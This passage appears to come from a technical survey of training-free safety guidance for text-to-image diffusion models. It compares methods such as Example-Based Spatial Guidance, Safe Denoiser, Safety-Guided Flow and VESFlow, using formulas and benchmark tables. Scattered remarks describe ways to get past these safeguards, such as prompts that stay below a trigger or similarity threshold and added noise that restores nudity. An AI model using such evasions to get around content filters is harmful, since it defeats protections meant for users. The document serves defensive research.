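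On 379 I2P prompts, some of which involve several harms, a vision-language model checked each image for all seven categories. The average rate per category fell from 37.8% without a safeguard to 15.9% with CALM, but this average doesn't measure how often two harms were removed from the same image. Park and colleagues compared CALM directly with CASG only on Ring-A-Bell, where 7.6% of attacks succeeded against CALM, and that test measured only nudity. The limit of three categories may not matter much, since allowing all seven gave the same attack success rate of 6.7% in a small test on samples of 30 prompts.

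## Example-Based Spatial Guidance: correcting only part of the image

Conflict-aware guidance and CALM select which harm to steer away from, but they don't locate it in the image. A nude figure on a beach may fill a fifth of the image, and any change to the sea and sky only takes the picture further from the prompt. Several methods try to limit the correction to the region that contains the harm, and Example-Based Spatial Guidance also gives the sampler replacement content for that region.

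### The extreme values of a concept direction

Selective correction goes back to *SEGA* (2023), a method by Brack, Friedrich and colleagues for editing images with text. They found that the numbers in a concept direction follow a bell curve, with most close to zero. The most extreme 1% to 5% were enough to add glasses to a face, while changing the style of a whole image took about 10%. The extreme numbers for glasses clustered where the glasses would appear, so they form a rough mask without anyone having to draw one.

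SEGA adds these extreme values to the guided prediction, or subtracts them to remove something. For example, subtracting "male" and adding "female" changed an image of a king into one of a queen. Each direction changes so few numbers that several edits rarely interfere with each other. In tests that applied four edits to the same face, all four succeeded in 91% of images for one combination and 76% for another.

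Removing objects from a scene was harder. It succeeded in only 30% of cases, and the failures often left some of the objects in place. As a safeguard, SEGA still cut the share of flagged I2P images from 38% to 11% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yu and Moon, whose SP-Guard borrows SEGA's rule for its mask, measured 13.94% unsafe images and an LPIPS of 0.32 for SEGA, compared with 14.68% and 0.45 for a negative prompt. SEGA was about as safe as the negative prompt and changed the images less. But its rule always selects the most extreme 5% of values in a concept direction, so it selects something to correct even in a harmless landscape.

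### Finding the region with attention maps

A token's cross-attention weights across all positions in the latent form an attention map, which shows where the network is using that token. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used these maps to find nudity during denoising. At first it used the words "nude person", but the resulting maps also highlighted parts of the background and a cat.

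They then tuned the embedding of those words on eight generated images. Five contained nudity, which segmentation software had outlined, and three didn't. The tuning changed the embedding until its map matched the outlines, without changing the model's weights.

The sampler applies guidance only where the map is above a low threshold, and more strongly where the map's values are high or the region is large. According to the supplement to *Detect-and-Guide*, the sampler makes no correction when the region covers 80% or more of the latent, because a region that large usually means no object has formed yet.

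A correction limited to one region can be stronger and still do less damage to the image. In images generated from 931 sexual prompts in I2P, NudeNet found 1,070 exposed body parts without a safeguard, 207 with Safe Latent Diffusion at its Strong setting, 155 with SEGA and 86 with Detect-and-Guide. Adding the attention mask and variable strength to Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of detections it removed from 81% to 98%. It also kept harmless images closer to the originals, lowering FID from 41.14 to 28.04.

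Li and colleagues found that nudity was hard to remove when a prompt triggered an image the model had memorised from its training data. These images can take shape in fewer than five denoising steps, and the guidance doesn't start until after five.

Two related methods train extra components to find the region to correct. *Concept Replacer* (2024) replaces the unwanted content with something named in a second prompt, and *SafeCtrl* (2025) suppresses it through small modules placed beside the attention layers.

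### Families of paired examples

Example-Based Spatial Guidance needs no such training. Kil and colleagues propose it in the same paper where they compared using one safety concept in Safe Latent Diffusion with using all seven. The operator prepares a pack for each category of harm and divides it into families, usually four. For sexual content, the families are naked bodies, sexual acts, exposed body parts and suggestive poses.

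Each family contains short harmful phrases, safe counterparts and a few example images. "Naked body" is paired with "clothed body", and "knife attack" with "handshake". The software averages the embeddings within a family but keeps families separate, because blood and weapons look so different that their average would represent neither. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also represents a broad concept by several prototypes, but uses them only as negative guidance.

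During denoising, the method makes three decisions.

- **When to correct.** The sampler computes the cosine between the prompt direction and a direction for the whole category, much as SP-Guard does. Once the cosine exceeds a threshold, the correction switches on and stays on for the rest of the run.
- **Where to correct.** For each family, the software makes one attention map from the harmful phrases and another from the example images. The second is meant to catch harm that the prompt only implies. The software keeps the higher value at each position and assigns the position to the family that scores highest there.
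- **What to change.** The sampler adds the family's safe direction and subtracts its harmful one. Both directions start from $e_0$, which cancels out.

The full formula is

$$e = e_0 + s(e_p-e_0) + s_h\sum_f M_f\,(e_f^{\text{safe}}-e_f^{\text{harm}})$$

where $f$ runs over the families, $M_f$ is the family's mask and $s_h$ is the strength of the correction, which was 20 for nudity.

### One image through the method

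The following example uses the prompt "nude woman at a sunny beach". Its strength, threshold and mask formula come from the nudity tests, and the other numbers are illustrative.

In the first steps, the cosine is 0.45 and the sampler follows the prompt alone. At step 6 it reaches 0.62, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the correction switches on. The attention map for "naked body" is high on the woman and low elsewhere. The software rescales the map so that its values $A$ run from 0 to 1, then turns them into a mask:

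$$M = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-10(A-0.10))}$$

The next table follows two elements of the latent, for both of which the prompt alone would give 1.60.

| | On the body | In the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for "naked body" | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Prediction for "clothed body" | 0.28 | 0.120 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Correction | $-1.40$ | $-0.03$ |
| Guided value | 0.20 | 1.57 |

The sampler repeats this at each remaining step. If all goes well, the woman ends up in clothes on much the same beach.

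The mask reduces guidance outside the target area but doesn't remove it. Where the attention map is zero, this formula still gives 0.27, so the sky receives more than a quarter of the full strength. Multiplied by 20, this gives a weight of 5.4, not far below the 6.5 of a standard negative prompt. The sky hardly changes in this example because the two phrases lead to almost the same prediction there.

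The rescaling also gives every map a peak, even for a harmless picture. The mask can therefore show where nudity is most likely to be, but the trigger determines whether any correction is made.

### Why a named substitute helps

Subtracting a harmful direction moves the latent away from the harmful content but doesn't specify what to move it toward. For example, the latent can become less like "naked body" if the person is now clothed or if the body is missing from the image.

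With a substitute, the relation between noise predictions and probabilities gives

$$e^{\text{safe}}-e^{\text{harm}} \approx -\sigma_t\nabla\log\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid z_t)}{P(\text{harm}\mid z_t)}$$

The correction therefore raises the probability of "clothed body" relative to "naked body". Anything that supports both phrases equally, such as the presence of a person, largely cancels out. SEGA's king and queen example uses the same arithmetic.

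The ratio has no upper limit, so the correction can become too strong. Kil and colleagues warn that the beach picture may then drift towards a generic clothed person and lose other details of the prompt. The operator also has to choose what replaces each harm, and a poor choice can introduce a bias.

In the nudity tests, at most 1.4% of the method's images no longer showed a person, compared with 4.9% to 11.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion at Max. This is consistent with the safe direction helping, but none of the ablations removes it, so its contribution is unknown.

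### Results on nudity and other harms

The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B graded each image as safe, partial, full or not relevant. Kil and colleagues count safe and partial images as successes. The table gives the success rates in per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. FID measures the distance between the protected and unprotected models' images for harmless captions.

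| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.1 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 25.2 | – |
| ESD (changes weights) | 85.9 | 78.5 | 71.1 | 64.9 | 4.91 |
| SDD (changes weights) | 90.8 | 88.6 | 81.3 | 72.2 | 4.73 |
| RECE (changes weights) | 90.1 | 54.4 | 79.4 | 70.2 | 10.33 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 87.3 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 67.5 | 18.46 |
| SAFREE | 87.3 | 83.5 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 8.96 |
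| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | 97.2 | 96.2 | 84.2 | 97.4 | 6.31 |

Example-Based Spatial Guidance did best on all four sets, by a wide margin on P4D and a narrow one on MMA-Diffusion. The two fine-tuned models, ESD and SDD, changed harmless images slightly less than it did.

The prompts weren't written to defeat this method. In a separate test, the team added extra noise during denoising to bring the nudity back. They made 24 attempts for each Ring-A-Bell prompt and kept the image NudeNet scored worst. Only one of the 79 images was fully nude. The test doesn't cover an attacker who knows the pack, who could still look for prompts that keep the cosine below the threshold.

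For other harms, the team used 60 I2P prompts per category. In every column except the last, the safeguard targeted only that column's category. TRCE, the strongest competitor, changes the model's weights.

| Category | No safeguard | SAFREE | TRCE | Example-Based Spatial Guidance | The same, all seven packs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68.3 | 83.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 88.3 |
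| Violence | 36.7 | 73.3 | 68.3 | 88.3 | 85.0 |
| Self-harm | 43.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Shocking images | 15.0 | 81.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 88.3 |
| Illegal activity | 31.7 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 25.0 | 28.3 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Hate | 25.0 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Average | 35.0 | 54.5 | 64.8 | 73.6 | 73.1 |

The lead over TRCE is largest for violence, at 20 percentage points, followed by shocking images and hate. TRCE is ahead by only one image on self-harm and two on illegal activity.

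Using all seven packs together hardly lowered the average, whereas SAFREE's average fell from 54.5% to 41.9%. Separate directions for each family and region seem to avoid much of the dilution that a long safety concept can cause.

The method can also switch which of two harms it corrects at the same position, though it applies only one correction there at a time. The evidence for this is a single example, a prompt about a nude woman covered in blood. The software assigned 97% of the disputed positions to sexual content at the first step and 72% to violence by step 20.

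### What each part contributes

The next table shows the average success rate over the seven categories when the team changed one thing at a time.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.6% |
| One phrase pair per family, written by a language model | 69.8% |
| One average per category instead of families | 67.6% |
| Same settings for every category | 66.0% |
| Masks from example images only | 65.7% |
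| Masks from phrases only | 65.0% |
| No trigger, so correction at every step | 63.8% |

Much of the lead over TRCE comes from tuning the settings for each category. With shared settings, the lead shrinks to 1.2 percentage points, or about five of 420 images. The packs matter less than the tuning, and even hastily written ones work well.

Without the trigger, the method corrected every step and became less safe. The share of shocking images graded "full" rose from 3.3% to 35.0%. This may be because the first steps contain no clear figure to redirect, so the correction may shape the scene unpredictably. Negative prompts can backfire similarly when the sampler applies them in the first steps.

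Example phrases and images help with different harms. Removing the phrases lowered success on illegal activity from 46.7% to 31.7%, and removing the images lowered success on self-harm from 58.3% to 35.0%.

### Newer models and computing cost

Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image in joint attention layers, so the team had to extract the maps differently and retune the settings. On the same I2P prompts, the average success rate rose from 41.2% without a safeguard to 65.0% with this method, compared with 51.0% for RECE and 47.9% for SAFREE. On prompts that describe harm through metaphors, the rate rose from 26.0% to 51.0%. On the violent metaphors it reached only 23%, but no other method exceeded 1%.

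The images also lost relevance more often on Stable Diffusion 3. The share graded "not relevant" on I2P rose from 14.3% without a safeguard to 21.4% with the method, and for self-harm it reached 48.3%. On FLUX.1-dev, the method raised success on I2P from 50.2% to 80.5%, but the team tested no other safeguard on that model.

With four families, each step takes about 11 noise predictions: the usual two, one for the trigger, and two for each family (one harmful, one safe). In a timing test on violent prompts, an image took 14.0 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 2.6 without a safeguard and about 9 with Safe Latent Diffusion. If the trigger never fires, the sampler needs only three predictions per step, so harmless images could take much less time.

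Reducing the number of steps from 50 to 10 cut the method's running time to 2.8 seconds. It still succeeded on 60.2% of the I2P prompts, more than SAFREE did with 50 steps.

### Four grades instead of yes or no

Kil and colleagues object that yes/no classifiers such as NudeNet and Q16 can count a ruined image as safe, such as a portrait turned into coloured noise. NudeNet can also flag ordinary swimwear, so a developer who optimises for its score has a reason to correct too much.

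For nudity, the four grades mean:

- **Safe:** a person is present and fully covered.
- **Partial:** some sensitive areas are exposed, as with lingerie or a topless figure wearing trousers.
- **Full:** the image shows explicit nudity.
- **Not relevant:** no human figure is present.

The four-way grader can reverse the rankings from Q16. On the I2P prompts for self-harm, Q16 flagged 13.3% of images from Safe Latent Diffusion at Max and 55.0% from Example-Based Spatial Guidance. Under the four-way grader, Safe Latent Diffusion had a success rate of only 5.0%, because 86.7% of its images were classified as irrelevant, while Example-Based Spatial Guidance had a success rate of 58.3%.

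Loss of relevance doesn't explain every reversal. The next table compares three methods on nudity. One of them combines SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, which steers generation away from example images. All figures are percentages of images.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell: flagged by NudeNet | Graded full | Not relevant | P4D: flagged by NudeNet | Graded full | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
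| RECE | 8.9 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 13.9 | 1.3 | 28.5 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 25.8 | 4.0 |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | 11.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

The criticism applies well to RECE, which scores well on NudeNet partly because many of its images contain no people. But for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow on P4D, the grader labeled 25.8% of images as full nudity, while NudeNet flagged only 6.0%. These results differ on whether the images show nudity at all, and the ranking of the two guidance methods depends on which result is correct.

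The success rate counts partial images, which many operators would reject. For self-harm, they account for 48.3 of the rate's 58.3 percentage points. "Not relevant" refers to the category of harm rather than to the prompt, so a clothed person counts as safe even in the wrong setting. An image from which the guidance has cleanly removed a weapon may also count as a failure if nothing else in it relates to violence.

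### How well the grader matches people

Twenty volunteers rated 400 images from the unprotected model, SAFREE and Example-Based Spatial Guidance. The team compared the grader's ratings with the volunteers' majority vote on the 328 images that received at least three votes.

The grader and people gave the same grade for 62.2% of images, or 82.6% when safe and partial were counted as one grade. Agreement on this merged scale was 93.0% for sexual content but only 70.0% for harassment. The grader was most reliable at identifying irrelevant images. People agreed with all 79 that it graded irrelevant, and it missed only four others.

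The grader was much too strict about severe harm. People agreed with 32 of the 85 full violations it reported. It also found only 164 successes where people found 211, so the published success rates are probably too low overall. Kil and colleagues don't report agreement separately for each method, so it's unclear whether this strictness affects them all equally. The volunteers saw no images from SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, so their votes can't settle the disagreement between the grader and NudeNet about that method.

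## Safety-Guided Flow: example images, timing and few-step models

Example-Based Spatial Guidance uses example images to find the region to correct, but it takes the direction of the correction from phrases such as "naked body". *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Safe Denoiser, which takes the direction from images too. It steers away from a stored set of unwanted pictures and needs no text to describe them.

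This helps when the prompt gives no hint of the problem. When asked for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, although the prompt mentioned neither the artist nor the work. With four versions of the painting as examples, Safe Denoiser kept Barbie and dropped Munch's style. This is only one hand-picked prompt, but it shows the kind of case that a safeguard based on suspicious words would miss.

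### Splitting the estimate in two

At each step, the sampler's preview $\hat{x}$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noise. Some of these images are safe and the others are unsafe. If $p$ is the probability that the image under the noise is unsafe, the preview is a mixture of two averages:

$$\hat{x} = (1-p)\,\hat{x}_{\text{safe}} + p\,\hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe average gives

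$$\hat{x}_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\hat{x} - p\,\hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-p} = \hat{x} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,(\hat{x} - \hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.2 and, for one element of the latent, the ordinary preview is 0.10 and the unsafe average is 0.50. The odds are 0.25, so the safe average is $0.10 + 0.25 \times (0.10 - 0.50) = 0$. Mixing the two averages gives $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.10$, which matches the ordinary preview.

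Koulischer and colleagues use the same weight, $p/(1-p)$, for negative prompts. With exact values for $p$ and the unsafe average, a sampler would produce the model's usual range of images without the unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. Half the correct weight left some samples in the unsafe region, while twice that weight also kept samples away from nearby safe points.

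### Estimating the unsafe part

Neither quantity is known for real images. For the unsafe average, Safe Denoiser substitutes a weighted average of the stored examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Each example gets a similarity score that falls with its distance from the preview:

$$k_n = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat{x}-x_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad w_n = \frac{k_n}{\sum_m k_m}$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls, and $w_n$ is the example's share of the average.

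The odds are harder to estimate because they also depend on how well the latent fits the safe images, which would mean comparing it with nearly all the training data at every step. Kim and colleagues leave that part out. They use the average similarity $\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n k_n$, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ that they tune by hand:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{safe}} \approx \hat{x} + \eta\beta\left(\hat{x} - \sum_n w_n x_n\right)$$

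If two examples have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and $\beta$ is 0.4. At $\eta = 0.33$, the value used alongside SAFREE, the weight is 0.13.

This is very different from the exact rule. In the printed formula, $\beta$ can't exceed 1, so the weight can't exceed $\eta$. A weight of 0.33 corresponds to a $p$ of only 25%, even when the latent is almost certain to become an unsafe image. The cap avoids the extreme sensitivity near $p = 1$ that Choi and colleagues criticise in Dynamic Negative Guidance, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to the version people can run.

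Safe Denoiser can work alone or alongside a text-based safeguard. When used with a safeguard, it replaces only the preview made without text and leaves the terms for the prompt and the safety concept unchanged. It makes no correction when $\beta$ is below a threshold. An intermediate threshold worked better than correcting every image.

### A repelling force

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, reach nearly the same formula from another starting point. They treat the examples as objects that repel the preview. The force comes from a potential $E$, based on maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. Only one part of this measure changes with the preview, and it rises as the average similarity to the examples falls. The direction in which $E$ rises fastest is

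$$\nabla E = \frac{2\beta}{\sigma^2}\left(\hat{x} - \sum_n w_n x_n\right)$$

The sampler adds $\lambda\nabla E$ to the preview, where $\lambda$ is the strength. For a fixed $\sigma$, this is Safe Denoiser's correction with a different constant in front. In practice, the two methods differ in strength, timing and the choice of $\sigma$, which Safety-Guided Flow recalculates from the distances to the nearest few examples.

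For a single example at distance $d$, the force is proportional to $d\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$. It approaches zero far away, is strongest at $d = \sigma$, and is zero if the preview matches the example exactly, because there is no direction to push in. In an earlier method, Shielded Diffusion, the force keeps growing as the preview approaches an example and is zero beyond a set radius. Kim and colleagues present Shielded Diffusion as a special case of their method, but they match the strength of the two forces at only one chosen distance.

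### Tests with example images

For nudity, both teams used the same 515 examples, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from I2P prompts. They added each method to Safe Latent Diffusion and to SAFREE. The first three columns show the percentage of adversarial prompts that produced nudity according to NudeNet.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
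| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.04 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.47 |
| with Safe Denoiser | 35.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 36.59 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 | 36.83 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.29 |
| with Safe Denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 | 22.55 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 | 23.73 |

The example images helped in every case, and Safety-Guided Flow did better than Safe Denoiser. The largest gain was for Safe Latent Diffusion on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts avoid explicit words. Safe Denoiser alone reduced the rate on that set from 96.2% to 63.3%. Decoupled Safety Control, tested on the same prompts with the same baseline figures, let through fewer attacks than Safety-Guided Flow on all three sets, whichever safeguard it was added to.

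The choice of detector may make both methods look better than they are. NudeNet selected the example images, keeping those with a nudity score above 0.6, and then classified the results at the same threshold. The methods therefore steer away from exactly what NudeNet recognises. NudeNet and Kil and colleagues' grader also give conflicting results for Safety-Guided Flow's images, which adds to this doubt.

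Safe Denoiser helped less with broader categories of harm. With 3,000 examples from all seven I2P categories, it lowered Safe Latent Diffusion's average rate on CoPro from 17.0% to 15.1%. The rate for self-harm fell from 24.7% to 16.9%, but the rates for hate and shocking images rose slightly. A few thousand pictures probably cover nudity much better than hate, which has no typical appearance.

The most worrying result comes from a test without text. Kim and colleagues used Safe Denoiser to stop a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes from generating chihuahuas. A classifier recognised 68% of the model's chihuahuas without Safe Denoiser and none with it. But the classifier's accuracy on images of the other 999 classes fell from 76% to 14%. They say the method excels at those classes, but this is true only in comparison with Shielded Diffusion, which reduced accuracy to 1%. The loss shows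 that the correction can damage images unrelated to the examples when the sampler applies it to every image.

The methods add little computing time because they compare the preview with stored data and don't run the network again. With 515 examples, Safe Denoiser added 0.02 seconds to SAFREE's 4.22 seconds per image, and Safety-Guided Flow added 0.10 seconds. However, the operator has to collect and store the unwanted images. In tests with 200 to 500 examples, protection improved as the set grew.

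### The case for steering early

In the nudity tests, Safe Denoiser acts only in the noisiest 22% of the process, or about 11 steps of 50. Kim and colleagues chose this window because early steps set the overall structure and correcting late steps damaged the images. The exact rule holds at every step, but the approximation works poorly late in a run. The true unsafe average would then be close to a single sharp picture, and a blend of stored pictures is a poor substitute for it.

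For Safety-Guided Flow, Kim and colleagues try to prove that early steering is better. They borrow a tool from robotics, the control barrier function, which engineers use to keep robots away from obstacles. It is a number $h$ that is positive where the latent is safe, negative where it is unsafe and zero at the border. Let $u$ be the time since the start of generation and $s_c$ a deadline by which the latent should be safe. If ordinary denoising changes $h$ at a rate of at most $L$ times its size, and the force always increases $h$ near the border, they conclude that a push at time $u$ counts in proportion to

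$$e^{L(s_c-u)}$$

This version assumes a constant $L$. With $L = 5$ and a deadline of 0.4, a push at the start would count $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as much as the same push at the deadline.

The argument holds while the latent is on the unsafe side. In the worst case, denoising carries it further into the unsafe region, and faster the deeper it already is, so an early push prevents more of the damage. On the safe side, the same assumption allows denoising to pull the latent back towards the border, so an early push would wear off and a late one would have more effect. The proof treats both sides as if denoising always widened a safe margin, which doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that the real force may not point away from the border as the proof requires.

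So the case for guiding early rests mainly on the experiments. Kim and colleagues added Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE and varied when the guidance was active. On all three sets of nudity prompts, the fewest attacks succeeded when it acted only in the first 20% or 40% of the denoising process. Moving a 20% window later made the guidance less effective, as did extending the window, whether they kept the strength per step or the total guidance the same.

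Surprisingly, extra guidance at full strength brings nudity back. Kim and colleagues suggest that prolonged guidance destabilises denoising and leaves some samples stuck near the unsafe region. The strength of the guidance may also contribute, because these tests used a $\lambda$ of 0.03, 20 times the value used for the table above, so weaker guidance might work over a longer window.

A test on copying gave a different result. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it reproduced its training images, then used those images as the examples to avoid. Among the 5% of outputs most similar to the training set, similarity fell from 0.437 to 0.317 with guidance throughout and to 0.328 with early guidance (0.338 in a second table). Guidance throughout therefore prevented slightly more copying, but early guidance gave better image quality, with an FID of 32.44 compared with 43.07.

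### Early steering or a warm-up

Over 50 denoising steps, Safety-Guided Flow with a 20% window corrects only the first 10, while Safe Latent Diffusion at its Medium setting corrects only the last 40.

Schramowski and colleagues use a warm-up that delays guidance to protect the composition, but an unwanted figure may already be part of it when the guidance starts. Guiding only the early steps can prevent the figure from forming and lets the later steps produce clean detail, but it may change the whole scene.

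Research on negative prompts supports delaying guidance. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) found that a negative prompt takes effect much later than an ordinary prompt, and that using it too early can distort the image's structure. According to the summary of this work in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025), an early negative prompt can pull the image towards the unwanted object more strongly than the ordinary prompt does, and so create that object. The object then tends to persist because the noise predictions at neighbouring steps are highly correlated.

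These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments had different goals. Someone removing a mustache wants the rest of the portrait to stay the same. In the nudity tests, the naked figure often makes up most of the scene, and NudeNet doesn't measure whether the rest of the image stayed the same. The source of the direction may also matter, since a text direction depends on what the network can already detect in the noise, while stored images provide a definite direction from the first step.

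Other results also count against a universal rule. Example-Based Spatial Guidance became less safe when it corrected from the first step instead of waiting for its trigger. In the chihuahua test, Safe Denoiser skipped the noisiest 20% of the process and still removed every chihuahua. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how far each window moved a picture from its unguided version, so their tests can't show how much early steering changes composition.

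The early window has nevertheless spread to models that write text by filling in masked words over several steps. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) and *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) both adopt it along with Safe Denoiser's rule. The theory is weaker for text models. Kim and colleagues assume that changes get smaller towards the end of generation, but note that some fast text models do the opposite, filling in more words in later steps. Yusuf and colleagues add the condition that unsafe material makes up only a small part of what the model has learned, and recommend retraining when it doesn't hold.

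### Flow models and why few steps are a problem

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, which connects each image $x_0$ to a sample of noise $x_1$ by a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network predicts a velocity $v$, its estimate of $x_1 - x_0$, and the sampler moves in the opposite direction, from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$. The preview at time $t$ is $z_t - tv$.

Flow models need more than one step because the velocity changes along the way. The network averages over all the images that could lie under the noise, and this average changes as the picture becomes clearer. The paths are still nearly straight, so flow models need fewer steps than older diffusion models. MeanFlow trains the network to predict the average velocity over a whole interval, which lets the sampler take longer steps. A MeanFlow version of FLUX makes an image in four steps.

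Few-step models leave little room for guidance. Four equal steps end at $t = 0.75$, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, while an early window covering the first 20% closes at $t = 0.80$, before the first step ends. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, therefore count no guided steps for Safety-Guided Flow in its original setting. Widening the window doesn't fully solve the problem, because the method relies on many small pushes adding up, and with four steps each push has to be so large that it may damage the image.

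Safety-Guided Flow's code also mixes fresh noise into the latent after each correction. The remaining steps remove this noise in a long run, but a short run has too few of them, so the noise may undo the correction. On FLUX with eight steps, Choi and Yoon found that 64.6% of Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded without a safeguard. With Safety-Guided Flow, 81.0% succeeded with the amount of added noise used for Stable Diffusion 1, 72.2% with the smaller amount used for Stable Diffusion 3, and 60.8% with no added noise. The test used only 79 prompts, so the drop from 64.6% to 60.8% is a difference of three images.

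### Editing the velocity

Choi and Yoon propose VESFlow, which computes what the velocity would be if the finished image had to be safe. For a flow model, the velocity depends on the gradient of the log probability of the latent. Adding the condition "safe" and applying Bayes' rule changes the velocity by

$$\Delta v = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla\log P(\text{safe}\mid z_t)$$

To estimate this probability, VESFlow runs an ordinary image classifier on the preview. If $g$ is the classifier's probability that the preview is unsafe, the formula becomes

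$$\Delta v \approx \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g}{1-g} = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}\,\nabla\log g$$

The odds appear again, with a classifier's estimate in place of $p$. The sampler moves against the velocity, so adding $\Delta v$ makes the preview less likely to be unsafe. If the classifier is confident that the preview is safe, the correction is close to zero.

The factor $t/(1-t)$ makes the correction strongest at the start, where it would be infinite, so Choi and Yoon cap it. With the cap they used for MeanFlow, the factors for four equal steps are about 16.7, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.3. The first step therefore gets 80% of the total weight, although its preview is the blurriest. Choi and Yoon acknowledge that the classifier's output for a blurry average can differ from the average of its outputs for the sharp images that make it up. This error is likely to be largest at the first step,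 where the correction is strongest.

VESFlow first compares the prompt's CLIP embedding with those of a list of unsafe words. To avoid altering images from harmless prompts, it edits the velocity only if the highest similarity is above 0.3.

### Results on FLUX and MeanFlow

The tests used a smaller version of FLUX with eight steps and its MeanFlow version with four. For nudity, Choi and Yoon used a LAION detector for guidance and NudeNet for evaluation, so the method wasn't optimising for the same classifier that evaluated it. For violence, they trained a small classifier on I2P images for guidance and used Q16 for evaluation. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Differential Vector Erasure steers towards a named substitute, such as "dressed" for nudity.

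| Model and method | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FLUX, 8 steps** | | | | |
| No safeguard | 64.6 | 66.5 | 82.4 | 62.31 |
| ESD (changes weights) | 59.5 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 58.96 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 29.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 61.15 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2 | 63.2 | 88.4 | 62.22 |
| VESFlow | 26.6 | 5.2 | 42.8 | 62.07 |
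| **MeanFlow, 4 steps** | | | | |
| No safeguard | 70.9 | 41.7 | 80.8 | 59.95 |
| ESD (changes weights) | 67.1 | 28.7 | 48.4 | 69.00 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 57.0 | 33.1 | 68.8 | 64.30 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 65.8 | 33.0 | 76.0 | 60.50 |
| VESFlow | 15.2 | 7.5 | 49.6 | 59.98 |

VESFlow is clearly the best of these methods against nudity on MeanFlow. On FLUX, it beats Differential Vector Erasure by only two images on Ring-A-Bell, but by much more on MMA-Diffusion. It is not the best against violence on either model. Choi and Yoon object that Differential Vector Erasure removes the request along with the violence, and show an example where a prompt about a man with a gun produced an unrelated outdoor scene. Their measurements on nudity prompts support this objection. On a score that predicts how well people think an image fits its prompt, the unprotected model got 0.261, VESFlow 0.259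 and Differential Vector Erasure 0.220. Pairing the prompts with unrelated photographs gave 0.218.

The team also tested VESFlow without its first step. On FLUX, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell rose from 26.6% to 58.2%, close to the 64.6% without a safeguard. On MeanFlow it rose to 26.6%, from 15.2% with the standard cap and 6.3% with a looser one. This supports early steering, but the formula puts most of its weight on the first step, so omitting that step was bound to weaken the safeguard.

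In the same test, guiding the first step worsened image quality for harmless prompts. With the similarity check turned off and the guidance at three times its normal strength, FID on COCO captions (lower is better) was 67.47 with the first step included and 61.47 without it. Early steering is therefore most useful when something else, here the similarity check on the prompt, has already picked out the risky requests. There is more reason to start later when a safeguard corrects every image.

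With the check turned on, VESFlow barely changed harmless images. Their average LPIPS distance from the unguided images was 0.002, compared with 0.341 for Safety-Guided Flow. Generation took 0.96 seconds when the check let a prompt through, 2.16 seconds when VESFlow edited every step, and 0.95 seconds without a safeguard. But the check is an obvious target for attacks, because a prompt that stays below the threshold gets no protection. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 let 54.4% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks through on FLUX.

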